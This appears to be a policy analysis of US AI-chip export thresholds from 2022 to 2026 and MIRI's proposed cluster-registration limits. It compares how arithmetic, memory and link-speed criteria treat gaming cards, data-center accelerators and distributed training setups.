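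These estimates cover only the amount of arithmetic, not the loss of quality. If 10,000 nodes need six times as much compute to reach the same quality, 100 days on a network as fast as Folding@home would produce a model about as good as one from a 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP run in a data center. At the per-card speed of the 96-card Puro-2B run, 1,000 RTX 5090s in one place would do 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven months.

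## How US export rules have combined peak arithmetic with other features

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022 and has several times changed which chip features determine what is restricted. Most versions of the rules use peak arithmetic performance, and some also use link speed, chip area or memory bandwidth. After most of the changes, NVIDIA released a chip just below the new limit, so the rules show how each kind of threshold works when the manufacturer can redesign its products.

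### October 2022: arithmetic and link speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's first rule on AI chips required a license only for chips that met two conditions. The first was a peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, that came to at least 4,800 when multiplied by the bit length of the operations. This product was an early form of total processing performance (TPP). The second was a bandwidth of at least 600 GB/s to other chips, summed over both directions and all connections, excluding traffic to the chip's own memory.

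The A100 just meets both thresholds for requiring a license, with an arithmetic score of 4,992 and 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. The RTX 4090, which went on sale the same month the rule was issued, has a higher arithmetic score of 5,285, but its PCIe link provides only 64 GB/s, so it needed no license.

The Bureau's general reasons were that advanced chips help China design weapons, plan military operations and run mass surveillance. These reasons concern computing power as a whole and don't explain why link speed should matter. The link test was probably meant to separate chips built for large clusters from chips built for single computers, and it exempted every gaming card.

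NVIDIA responded with the A800 in November 2022 and the H800 a few months later. Both have 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, and their PCIe connections bring the totals to 464 and 528 GB/s, still below the rule's 600 GB/s threshold. The A800 kept the A100's peak BF16 throughput and memory, and the H800 kept the H100's. The slower link had to be built into the hardware, because the rule also covered chips that someone could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s.

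The earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model shows roughly how much the H800's slower link can matter. Suppose eight chips split every layer and none of the traffic overlaps with arithmetic. If all-reduce speed falls in proportion to link speed, from 370 to 164 GB/s, each layer takes 5.6 milliseconds on H800s, 40 percent longer than the 4.0 milliseconds on H100s. That is close to a worst case, because programs can overlap part of the traffic with arithmetic or divide the model in another way, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on H800s without tensor parallelism.

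The limit on link speed was also high, so the H800's success doesn't show that link speed is irrelevant. A limit of 300 GB/s would have covered both the A800 and the H800 and still exempted every gaming card. NVIDIA could then have reduced the link speed further, but training on the resulting chip would have been slower.

The 2022 rule also restricted chips for use in Chinese supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. (One petaFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s.) About 1,900 RTX 5090s reach the 32-bit limit, because gaming cards are fast at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, while about 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit limit. The 1,900 gaming cards have the same BF16 training peak as about 400 H100s. RTX 5090s therefore reach the rule's limits with just over a quarter of the BF16 peak that H100s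 have when they reach them.

### October 2023: arithmetic and chip area

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had learned of other chips with nearly the same ability to train AI models as the ones it controlled. The description fits the A800 and H800. Its new rule replaced the link test with a second measure, performance density:

performance density = TPP / applicable die area in square millimeters

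The die is the piece of silicon that holds the chip's circuits. The applicable area includes only logic dies made with three-dimensional transistors. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832 and a die of 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 19.4, compared with 6.0 for the A100.

The Bureau's document is confusing about the link test. In one reply to a public comment, the Bureau states that the revised control keeps the test, but the law firm Baker McKenzie reports that the revision removed it. The thresholds in Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) also use TPP rather than link speed.

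The table gives the limits for chips designed or marketed for data centers. The lower-tier figures come from the trade publication Export Compliance Daily.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The Bureau added performance density to stop buyers from combining many small data-center chips to match a restricted one. For example, a manufacturer could divide an H100's circuits among four chips, each with a TPP of about 3,960. A limit of 4,800 on TPP alone would not cover them. But each chip would also have a quarter of the H100's area, so its performance density would still be 19.4, which would put it in the upper tier. The manufacturer would have to divide the circuits among ten chips to bring each one's TPP below 1,600.

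This reasoning treats a group of small chips as equal to one large chip with the same total peak. That is a reasonable approximation for data-center chips with fast links between them. For gaming cards, its accuracy depends on the size of the model and how the program divides the model among the cards, as the measured runs showed.

### The H20: most of the arithmetic removed

The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so the new rule required a license to sell it to China. NVIDIA replaced it with the H20, which went on sale in 2024.

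The H20 uses a die the size of the H100's, with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. Its TPP is 2,368, which divided by the die area of 814 square millimeters gives a performance density of 2.9. The chip would have fallen in the lower tier if its TPP had reached 2,400, because its density is above 1.6, or if its density had reached 3.2, because its TPP is above 1,600. A chip with a die this large reaches the TPP limit of 2,400 before the density limit of 3.2, and the H20 is at almost 99 percent of that TPP limit.

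The performance density limit therefore gives manufacturers a reason to use a large die for a slow chip. A smaller die with the same TPP would cost less to make but have a higher density. At 600 square millimeters, for instance, the density would be 3.9, above the limit of 3.2.

The H20 had 15 percent of the H100's peak arithmetic speed, but the rule did not limit its memory or links. NVIDIA gave it more memory than the H100, higher memory bandwidth and the same NVLink speed. Under the earlier rules, NVIDIA had done the opposite with the H800, keeping the H100's peak arithmetic speed but slowing the link.

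This loss hurt training much more than the H800's slower link did. In tests by Yan and colleagues, the H20 trained models far more slowly than the H800 but generated text about as fast. The 2023 criterion therefore restricted training but did not cover a chip that was very good at running finished models and generating answers for reinforcement learning.

### The exception for gaming cards

The performance density limit alone would have covered many ordinary gaming cards, because their chips are small for the arithmetic they do. The RTX 5080 has a TPP of about 3,600 and a die of 378 square millimeters, for a density of 9.5, well above the A100's. The exemption described earlier, for chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centers, keeps the limit from covering such cards.

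Whether the rule covers a chip can therefore depend on how its manufacturer sells it. NVIDIA's L4 is a small server card with a TPP of about 1,940 and a performance density of 6.6, which puts it in the upper tier. The RTX 4070 Ti is a gaming card that uses the same chip design and has a higher TPP, about 2,570, but it needs no license. The 4070 Ti has half the L4's memory, 12 GB instead of 24, but memory capacity is not one of the rule's criteria.

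The test also depends on what the manufacturer intended, not on what the buyer does. Press reports describe workshops in China that move RTX 4090 chips to new circuit boards with server-style fans and 48 GB of memory. The modified cards suit a data center better than any card NVIDIA sold as an RTX 4090. Buyers can therefore sometimes increase a card's memory capacity after the sale.

The RTX 4090's TPP is too high for the exemption, but the Bureau also created a license exception, Notified Advanced Computing, for the lower tier of data-center chips and for more powerful chips not meant for data centers. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, describes it as an exception for consumer-grade chips. An exporter must notify the Bureau before shipping such a chip to China and can proceed unless the Bureau replies that a license is required. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export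 Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) explains that the rule groups these gaming chips with less powerful chips that could still train large AI systems.

NVIDIA withdrew the RTX 4090 from its regular Chinese product line rather than rely on the exception for long-term sales, and released the RTX 4090 D in December 2023. The new card has 14,592 cores instead of 16,384 at the same clock speed, which lowers its TPP to 4,707. Its peak BF16 training rate fell from 165 to 147 TFLOP/s, while its memory and PCIe link stayed the same. Matching the total training peak of eight original cards therefore takes nine of the new ones.

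The RTX 5090 D followed in January 2025. NVIDIA advertises it at 2,375 "AI TOPS", a sparse FP4 rate. Halving that to get the dense rate and multiplying by four bits gives a TPP of 4,750, compared with 6,704 for the RTX 5090. But the RTX 5090's BF16 training rate, multiplied by 16 bits, gives only 3,352. NVIDIA could therefore meet the limit by slowing down FP4 and the operations with 16-bit running totals, without reducing the rate that matters for ordinary training.

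A chip factory may not know what a less familiar company's design is for. Under its January 2025 rule on chip factories, the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore presumes that an advanced logic chip belongs to the upper tier and is meant for data centers, unless an approved or authorized designer states otherwise or the chip meets other conditions, one of which is having fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), that limit will rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. A large gaming chip has more transistors than the limit allows, so a new company designing one would need another way to overcome the presumption.

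### December 2024: memory sold separately

China also makes its own accelerators, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, which need HBM that came mostly from South Korean companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added a control on HBM itself. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the wider package created eight new control entries and revised eight others for HBM, chipmaking equipment and related software.

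The criterion is memory bandwidth density, the bandwidth of a memory stack divided by its area, and the limit is 2 GB/s per square millimeter. An HBM3 stack, the type used in the H100, can deliver 819 GB/s from roughly 110 square millimeters, or about 7 GB/s per square millimeter. HBM in production at the time exceeded the limit. A license exception allows some sales of stacks below 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter.

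Graphics memory is far below the export limit on bandwidth per unit of package area. Each of the RTX 5090's 16 memory chips supplies 112 GB/s from a package of about 168 square millimeters, or 0.7 GB/s per square millimeter. A Chinese company could therefore still buy graphics memory and build an accelerator with it.

Because the limit was so low, redesigning HBM to fit under it made little sense, and no product comparable to the A800 followed. Press reports described Chinese companies stockpiling HBM before the rule came out. The control didn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so NVIDIA could still sell China the H20, which has 96 GB of HBM, although the same memory alone would have needed a license.

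### April 2025: memory and link bandwidth

The US government closed that gap in April 2025, when it told NVIDIA that H20 exports to China would require a license. NVIDIA disclosed the requirement in a securities filing and wrote that it also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

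The government communicated this in letters to companies and did not publish a rule, so the exact limits are less certain than the others in this section. Press reports based on a notice from Intel to its Chinese customers gave three, any one of which was enough to require a license:

- memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more
- link bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more
- a total of 1,700 GB/s or more for the two together

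The H20's memory bandwidth is almost three times the first limit. Its link bandwidth is slightly below the second (900 GB/s of NVLink plus 128 GB/s of PCIe). The H20 therefore needed a license mainly because of its memory bandwidth, the feature that made it so good at generating text. NVIDIA expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders it could no longer use. Within months, in July 2025, the government said it would grant licenses for the H20.

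In August 2025, NVIDIA released a second Chinese version of its top gaming card, the RTX 5090 D V2. It has 24 GB of memory instead of 32 and a 384-bit memory interface instead of 512-bit, which reduces its memory bandwidth from 1,792 to 1,344 GB/s. Its advertised arithmetic rate is unchanged. Adding 128 GB/s of PCIe link bandwidth brings the total to 1,472 GB/s, so the card is below all three reported limits, two of which the first version exceeded.

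Judging by the numbers, the card appears to have been a response to the April limits, but NVIDIA doesn't seem to have confirmed this, and using less memory also saves money. The RTX 6000D, a server card NVIDIA prepared for China in the same year, supports the link to the limits, because press reports put its memory bandwidth at 1,398 GB/s, 2 GB/s below the reported limit. It's less clear whether the government meant the limits to apply to gaming cards.

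The RTX 5090 D V2's narrower memory interface probably slows training very little. If the card keeps the RTX 5090's BF16 training rate, it needs 156 FLOP per byte of memory traffic to reach that rate, about the same as an A100 and well below an H100. The loss of 8 GB of memory is a bigger problem for training. The maximum speed of text generation falls by a quarter, from 128 to 96 tokens per second for a single stream from a 7-billion-parameter model.

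### January 2026: limits on arithmetic and memory bandwidth

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to export advanced chips to China with a presumption of denial. It now reviews applications case by case when the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The bandwidth limit counts both HBM and GDDR, which are types of DRAM.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
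|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,792 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The Bureau names the H200 and MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. It says it aims to protect American leadership in AI while allowing some sales. The limits include the previous generation of accelerators but exclude NVIDIA's Blackwell data-center chips, such as the B200.

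The 2022 rule covered a chip only if both its arithmetic and its link speed were high, so lowering either one was enough to avoid it. Under the 2026 rule, a chip faces a presumption of denial if it exceeds either the arithmetic limit or the memory bandwidth limit. If NVIDIA repeated its H20 approach and cut a B200's arithmetic to a TPP of 20,000 while keeping its memory, the chip would still exceed the bandwidth limit.

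Chips can also reach memory through another chip, which could have been a way around the limit. The rule therefore requires the exporter to count every connection to memory as either DRAM bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Interconnect bandwidth includes PCIe and NVLink but not connections between chips in the same package.

Neither link speed nor memory capacity has a limit of its own. The exporter has to declare both, along with TPP, memory bandwidth and peak power use, and explain any changes to the specifications since the chip's launch. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample and confirm that its arithmetic speed, memory and link speed don't exceed the declared values. Link speed and memory capacity don't determine which type of review a chip gets, but the Bureau can consider them when it decides on a license.

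Two further conditions make special versions for China less attractive. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the total TPP of the units an exporter sends to China can't exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers. A chip sold only in China, like the H20, has no American sales from which to calculate the allowance. The volume limit is based only on TPP, so a chip's memory and link speed don't affect it.

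### November 2026: remote access to data centers

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged this in 2023, in reply to a comment that computing work could move to data centers abroad. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a license for chips going to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

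According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The limit applies to a single data center, or to several whose networks let them share resources and balance work as a unit.

| Chip | Number that reaches 12 million TPP | BF16 training peak (petaFLOP/s) | Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
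| H100 | 758 | 750 | 2,500 |
| H20 | 5,068 | 750 | 20,300 |
| RTX 5090 | 1,790 | 375 | 3,200 |

These groups have the same TPP but very different capabilities. The H20s have eight times the H100s' memory bandwidth, so they could generate far more text. The RTX 5090s have half the H100s' peak training rate, because TPP overstates how fast gaming cards can train. The 758 H100s would do about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days at the utilization Meta reported for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. That is slightly less than DeepSeek needed to train V3.

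The new threshold covers only chips already subject to the controls on individual chips. RTX 5090s count, but gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800 appear not to, however many a data center has. Morrison Foerster also notes that the rule leaves out HBM sold separately.

The same rule adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. It also formally ends a worldwide licensing system that dates from January 2025 and that the government never enforced. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the technical limits for individual chips stay the same, so the 2023 thresholds still determine which gaming cards need a license.

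### The same chips under each rule

The table applies four of the criteria to the same eight chips. The April 2025 column uses the reported limits, on the assumption that they apply to every type of chip.

| Chip | October 2022: arithmetic and links | October 2023: arithmetic and density | April 2025: memory or links | January 2026: above either limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Covered | Covered | Covered | No |
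| H800 | Not covered | Covered | Covered | No |
| H20 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | No |
| RTX 4090 | Not covered | Covered, with notification exception | Not covered | No |
| RTX 4090 D | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | No |
| RTX 5090 | Not covered | Covered, with notification exception | Covered | No |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | No |
| B200 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Yes |

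The 2022 criterion separated gaming cards from accelerators better than any later one, but it did not cover the H800, which is far more useful for large training runs than any gaming card the criterion exempted. The 2023 criterion covers the H800 and the RTX 4090 but not the H20, which has far more memory and much faster links than the RTX 4090. The reported 2025 limits cover the H20 but not the RTX 4090.

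NVIDIA's redesigned H20, RTX 4090 D, RTX 5090 D and RTX 5090 D V2 reach 96 to 99 percent of the limits that seem to have shaped them. The effect on training therefore depended on which feature NVIDIA had to reduce and by how much. The H20's training peak is 85 percent lower than the H100's. The RTX 4090 D's is only 11 percent lower than the RTX 4090's, because the original card was barely above the threshold.

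## Whether thresholds should count memory and links as well as peak arithmetic

Most US export limits apply to individual chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk, has proposed a limit on clusters instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt the development of such AI. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP. To enforce this, countries would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and open it to inspection.

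### Why 16 H100s

The draft defines an H100-equivalent as 990 TFLOP/s in FP16 or a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,840. Sixteen of them come to 15,840 TFLOP/s or a TPP of 253,440. (The number 15,840 appears twice because the format has 16 bits and the cluster has 16 chips.)

Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long a cluster that size takes to reach the training limits. At half of their FP8 peak, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to do 10²² FLOP, the level that requires monitoring, and two years to do 10²⁴, the level that is banned. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore reach the first limit but would find it impractical to reach the second. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so few hobbyists would own that many.

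A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000, but may find it quite difficult to locate groups of fewer than 100. They would still consider lowering the limit to eight chips. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that even clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably.

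The original limit counts only arithmetic. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that high-bandwidth memory and other features affect training, but consider them less important than operations per second. Counting operations also suits the rest of the agreement, because a developer can estimate a run's total FLOP before it starts, but nobody knows what a model can do until after training.

The definition uses link speed only to decide which chips belong to the same cluster. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to work on the same job. The 25-gigabit threshold is about 400 times a typical home upload speed but a sixteenth of the speed of each server's network connection in the Puro-2B cluster. The test does not cover links inside a server, so 16 H100s count the same with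 or without NVLink.

### The memory limit and MIRI's simulator

In April 2026, MIRI announced a second limit. A cluster would also need registration if it had more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount on 16 H100s with 80 GB each. MIRI wanted to make it harder to train a large model on many small clusters, or nodes, connected over the internet. The agreement already prohibited this, but inspectors who found one unregistered node might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger network.

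The full analysis came out on May 28. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulates a developer whose nodes each stay within 16 H100-equivalents and communicate at 100 megabits per second. The developer has up to 740 days. The simulator estimates how much ordinary training in one place would produce an equally good model:

equivalent FLOP = FLOP performed × *η* × *χ*

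Here *η* is the fraction of the arithmetic's value that remains after the losses from distributed training. Exchanging data infrequently loses 2 to 10 percent of that value, and compressing the data loses about 1 percent. The largest loss comes from averaging copies of the model that have learned different things, which can leave between 15 and 90 percent of the value. The other factor, *χ*, is a penalty for training a model of the wrong size for the available compute, usually one that is too small.

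Memory matters because each node normally holds a full copy of the model. A node with 50 A100s has about the same peak arithmetic as one with 16 H100s, but its 4,000 GB of memory can hold a model with 250 billion parameters at 16 bytes each. The H100 node has 1,280 GB, which limits the model to roughly 91 billion parameters. A developer with H100 nodes can either train that smaller model on more text than is efficient, or split a larger model across several nodes and lose quality by compressing the activations the nodes exchange.

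For example, 34 nodes with 16 GH200s each could train a 160-billion-parameter model. They would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but distribution losses would reduce the effective compute to 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model's small size would reduce it to 6.4 × 10²⁴. Each node has 2,304 GB of memory, so the new memory limit would rule out this arrangement.

MIRI's April post claims that the memory limit nearly doubles an evader's cost and requires five times as many nodes. Rahman's full report gives the same fivefold figure but estimates the added cost at roughly 50 percent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. It rates the limit's effectiveness as medium against both state and non-state developers. It rates whistleblower programs and chip registries with location checks as high against non-state developers.

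Even the smaller cost increase doesn't apply across the whole range. In Rahman's results, the cheapest way to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, which the agreement bans, is with two nodes of 16 H100s costing $1.6 million. Each node has exactly 1,280 GB of memory, so the new limit still allows this setup at the same price. The cheapest setup for 10²⁶ FLOP also uses nodes of 16 H100s.

Between those sizes, the effect depends on the internet connection. At 100 megabits per second, the cheapest hardware for 10²⁵ FLOP is the GH200 network described above, at $30.7 million. At one gigabit per second, the cheapest is 16 nodes of 16 H100s, which the memory limit doesn't affect, at $12.9 million. The result is equivalent to 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of ordinary training, 11 percent less. Rahman considers the price of a fast connection negligible next to the price of a node, so an evader could probably avoid much of the extra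 cost by buying one.

The estimates also extrapolate a long way. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then applied them to as many as 250 times more copies. He thinks the conclusion that distributed training can pass the legal thresholds is robust, but the exact numbers above 10²⁶ FLOP are not.

Another weakness is that his largest models work out to 14 to 16 bytes of accelerator memory per parameter, which means the cards hold nearly everything. MegaTrain and RoundPipe keep most of that data in the host computer's ordinary memory, which the new limit doesn't count. A 250-billion-parameter model needs about 4 TB, or 2 TB in each of two servers with eight H100s apiece. By MegaTrain's calculation, each H100 would have to process about 15,500 tokens every time it fetched the weights, or about 250,000 for the 16-GPU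 node, which is a reasonable batch for a large model. Tests combining offloading on this scale with training over the internet are hard to find, but the method could considerably weaken a limit on accelerator memory.

MIRI's published texts are not yet consistent. Rahman's report recommends the change, and the April post describes it as already made. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026), dated May 12, still gives only the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and *Article II*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, still gave only that limit in June.

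### How many gaming cards fit

The number of RTX 5090s that fit under the limit depends on what a regulator counts. As given earlier, 75 cards fit by BF16 training rate and 37 by TPP, while 40 fit by memory. The definition adds up the TPP of each chip, so the limit as written allows 37.

The memory limit therefore changes nothing for RTX 5090s, which reach the TPP limit at 37 cards, with only 1,184 GB between them. Nor does it affect RTX 4090s, which reach the TPP limit at 47 cards and the memory limit at 53. Memory would matter for these cards only if regulators used the slower training rate, and it would then reduce the number of RTX 5090s from 75 to 40. The memory limit has a large effect on chips with more memory relative to their arithmetic. It reduces the number of H200s from 16 to nine, A100s from 50 to 16, and older RTX 3090s from 111 to 53.

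At the per-card speeds in the Puro-2B run, 37 RTX 5090s would need 13 to 16 days to do 10²² FLOP and about four years to do 10²⁴, which is roughly half the speed MIRI assumes for 16 H100s. The first phase of Puro-2B used 24 cards, well below the registration limit, so their owner would not have to report the cluster. But those cards could do 10²² FLOP in 20 days, and the owner would have to report a training run of that size.

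The wording of the memory limit matters more for other graphics cards. MIRI's April post refers to "high-bandwidth memory" when it explains the change, but the new definition says "accelerator memory." GDDR cards count toward the limit only under the second wording. Rahman's report specifies HBM and lists rendering farms with GDDR cards among the clusters the limit would leave alone. (One sentence gives 4,000 GB as the level that requires registration, which conflicts with the 1,280 GB stated elsewhere and is probably a mistake.)

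The RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB of GDDR7. Thirteen of these cards fit under the limit if GDDR counts, but 31 fit if only HBM counts. Those 31 cards have 2,976 GB of memory between them, more than the 2,304 GB on a node of 16 GH200s, which is one of the arrangements the memory limit is supposed to prevent. The PRO 6000s have slower links, but a limit that counted only HBM would still leave much of the same gap.

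### The case for counting more features

The argument for including memory and links in thresholds has four premises:

- Peak arithmetic overstates what consumer GPUs contribute to large training runs.
- The error is large enough to matter.
- Regulators can measure the features responsible.
- Counting those features makes a rule harder to evade.

MIRI's memory limit addresses a different error from the one in the first two premises. It covers chips that are more useful than their peak arithmetic suggests, such as A100s in small nodes. Someone who thinks gaming cards count for too much would need a rule that counts those cards for less, which an extra limit can't do.

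Better software is the main reason to doubt that peak arithmetic overstates the usefulness of consumer GPUs. Between the 2023 benchmark and LLMQ in 2025, training speed per RTX 4090 rose sixfold on models with about 7 billion parameters. The 96 RTX 5090s in the Puro-2B run were about as useful as H100s with the same peak training FLOP/s. If a legal threshold had discounted consumer GPUs based on the 2023 results, the discount would have been far too large two years later.

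However, these results come from small groups of cards, and batch size and network bandwidth constrain training much more in clusters of tens of thousands. The premise is therefore probably true of very large clusters but mostly false near MIRI's limit, where consumer cards had little or no disadvantage in the measured runs at equal peak training FLOP/s.

An earlier US proposal, as Rahman describes it, would have required companies to report clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and connections faster than 300 gigabits per second. At BF16 training rates, that compute threshold equals about 101,000 H100s or 477,000 RTX 5090s. A discount for gaming cards would be much easier to defend at that scale than at 16 H100s.

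At MIRI's limit, the error is about a factor of two, which is large enough to matter. Nearly all of it comes from how TPP is calculated, so a regulator could correct it by counting the 16-bit rate with 32-bit running totals, without considering memory or links.

A twofold error in comparing chips matters even though the uncertainty in the training limits may be larger, because the error affects some owners more than others and gives evaders a reason to buy whichever chips the rule undercounts. Uncertainty in the limits applies to all chips alike. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold per year, and says nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system.

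Overcounting consumer GPUs could also force small businesses to register. At the $2,000 price that Schultheis and Alistarh give, the 48 RTX 4090s that would trigger registration cost $96,000, not including the computers that hold them. That is about a fifth of the $500,000 that Scher and colleagues cite when they argue that the limit would affect few individuals. Few people own 48 such cards, but a gaming café or a small animation studio might.

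The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to a later annex, but that definition may include hardware that people can repurpose for AI. MIRI's *Summary* estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. At that ratio, 48 to 160 PCs in one building would reach the limit if their graphics chips counted. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes a similar problem with US export controls, which began to reach ordinary processors as designers added matrix units to them.

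Regulators can measure memory and links. The agreement's register already lists each cluster's interconnects and the type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips, so a regulator could calculate total memory capacity without collecting much more information. The type of chip also determines memory bandwidth.

Link speed is less straightforward to count because it depends partly on software, as Luo and colleagues showed with modified drivers. A regulator would have to choose between the speed of the physical connection and the speed the owner gets.

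Simple rules have an advantage because each added feature needs its own definition. The DGX Spark's CPU and GPU share 128 GB of memory, and MIRI's definition doesn't specify whether all of it counts as accelerator memory. An RTX 4090 may have 48 GB instead of 24 if a workshop has rebuilt it, so the product name doesn't always identify how much memory a card has. Laboratory tests like those in the January 2026 export rule can settle such questions for chips that pass through customs, but they are less useful for undeclared clusters.

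Lower limits also make undeclared clusters harder to find. Seventeen H100s, one more than the limit, draw about 12 kilowatts. Under the memory limit, a cluster of ten H200s drawing only 7 kilowatts would need registration. Regulators would have to look for smaller sites, although MIRI already doubts that they could find all the larger ones.

**Counting more features makes evasion harder.** Manufacturers have repeatedly designed chips to fit export limits, "sliding just under thresholds," as the Washington think tank CSIS put it in *Where the Chips Fall*. The commerce secretary at the time threatened to respond case by case. According to PC Gamer's *US gov fires a warning shot at Nvidia*, she said that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut line so that it could still do AI, she would "control it the very next day."

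A chip that had to stay below limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth and links at once would be a weaker substitute than the H20 was, because its manufacturer could keep fewer features. But new limits have to be introduced quickly. *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, reports that plans to control HBM leaked almost six months early, which gave Huawei time to stockpile a year's supply.

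Evading a cluster limit depends mostly on the buyer's choices. A developer can buy a different chip or divide the hardware among more sites. It can also split the model across gaming cards with little memory, as Pluralis did. Rahman adds that a run can mix several types of chip, so a developer could combine new hardware with older cards that no registry tracks.

MIRI replies that more nodes make an operation easier to discover. Each node needs equipment, a site and someone to install and maintain it, and each of those people could report it. This is a good argument for the memory limit where the limit increases the number of nodes, but a much weaker one for runs that would have used nodes of 16 H100s anyway.

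### Six criteria applied to four products

The RTX 5090, RTX PRO 6000, H20 and DGX Spark differ enough to show the effect each criterion would have. For each criterion, the table gives the largest number of each product whose total does not exceed that of 16 H100s. It includes two versions of peak arithmetic and omits intended market, which can't be added up across units.

| What the rule counts | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 | H20 | DGX Spark |
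|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, BF16 training rate | 75 | 31 | 107 | 126 |
| Peak, TPP | 37 | 31 | 107 | 126 |
| Memory capacity | 40 | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Memory bandwidth | 29 | 29 | 13 | 196 |
| Link speed | 112 | 112 | 16 | 288 |
| Measured training speed | 37 to 46 | No comparable test | About 140 | About 120 |

If a rule covers clusters that exceed either the arithmetic limit or a second limit, the stricter limit determines how many chips a cluster can have before the rule applies. If it covers only clusters that exceed both, the looser limit does. With limits on arithmetic and memory capacity, the first rule allows 13 H20 chips and the second allows 107.

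A threshold that counts only peak arithmetic is most lenient toward the H20. A group of 107 H20s has the same peak arithmetic as 16 H100s but eight times the memory and memory bandwidth. Gupta (2024) notes that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, says it trained its large language model Hunyuan-Large on H20s. The chip is therefore usable for serious training as well as for generating text.

A rule that covers any cluster above either a peak-arithmetic threshold or a memory-capacity threshold closes that gap, but it also covers some very weak clusters. Eleven DGX Sparks would need registration, although they train at less than a tenth of the rate of 16 H100s. At the speed Schultheis and Alistarh measured in BF16, the eleven Sparks would take almost five months to do 10²² FLOP. The Spark is a desktop machine for developers, and NVIDIA publishes instructions for pretraining a small language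 model on two of them.

Memory bandwidth would be the strictest limit on RTX 5090s, at 29 cards, even though it has little effect on how fast they train large models. A bandwidth limit would make more sense in a rule about running finished models or reinforcement learning, where there would also be good reason to limit H20s to 13.

A threshold on total link speed would separate the products by how well they work in conventional large clusters. Only 16 H20s fit under it, compared with 112 of either RTX card. But fast links matter less with methods such as DiLoCo, which can cut the traffic between GPUs by a factor of 1,000 or more, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*.

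A test of intended market is easy to apply to the H20 and the RTX 5090. The RTX PRO 6000 comes in workstation and server editions, so the answer would depend on the edition. The Spark is also hard to classify because it is made for AI but designed for desktop use. Buyers can also use chips outside their intended market. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that some consumer GPUs exempt from US controls could substitute for data-center chips.

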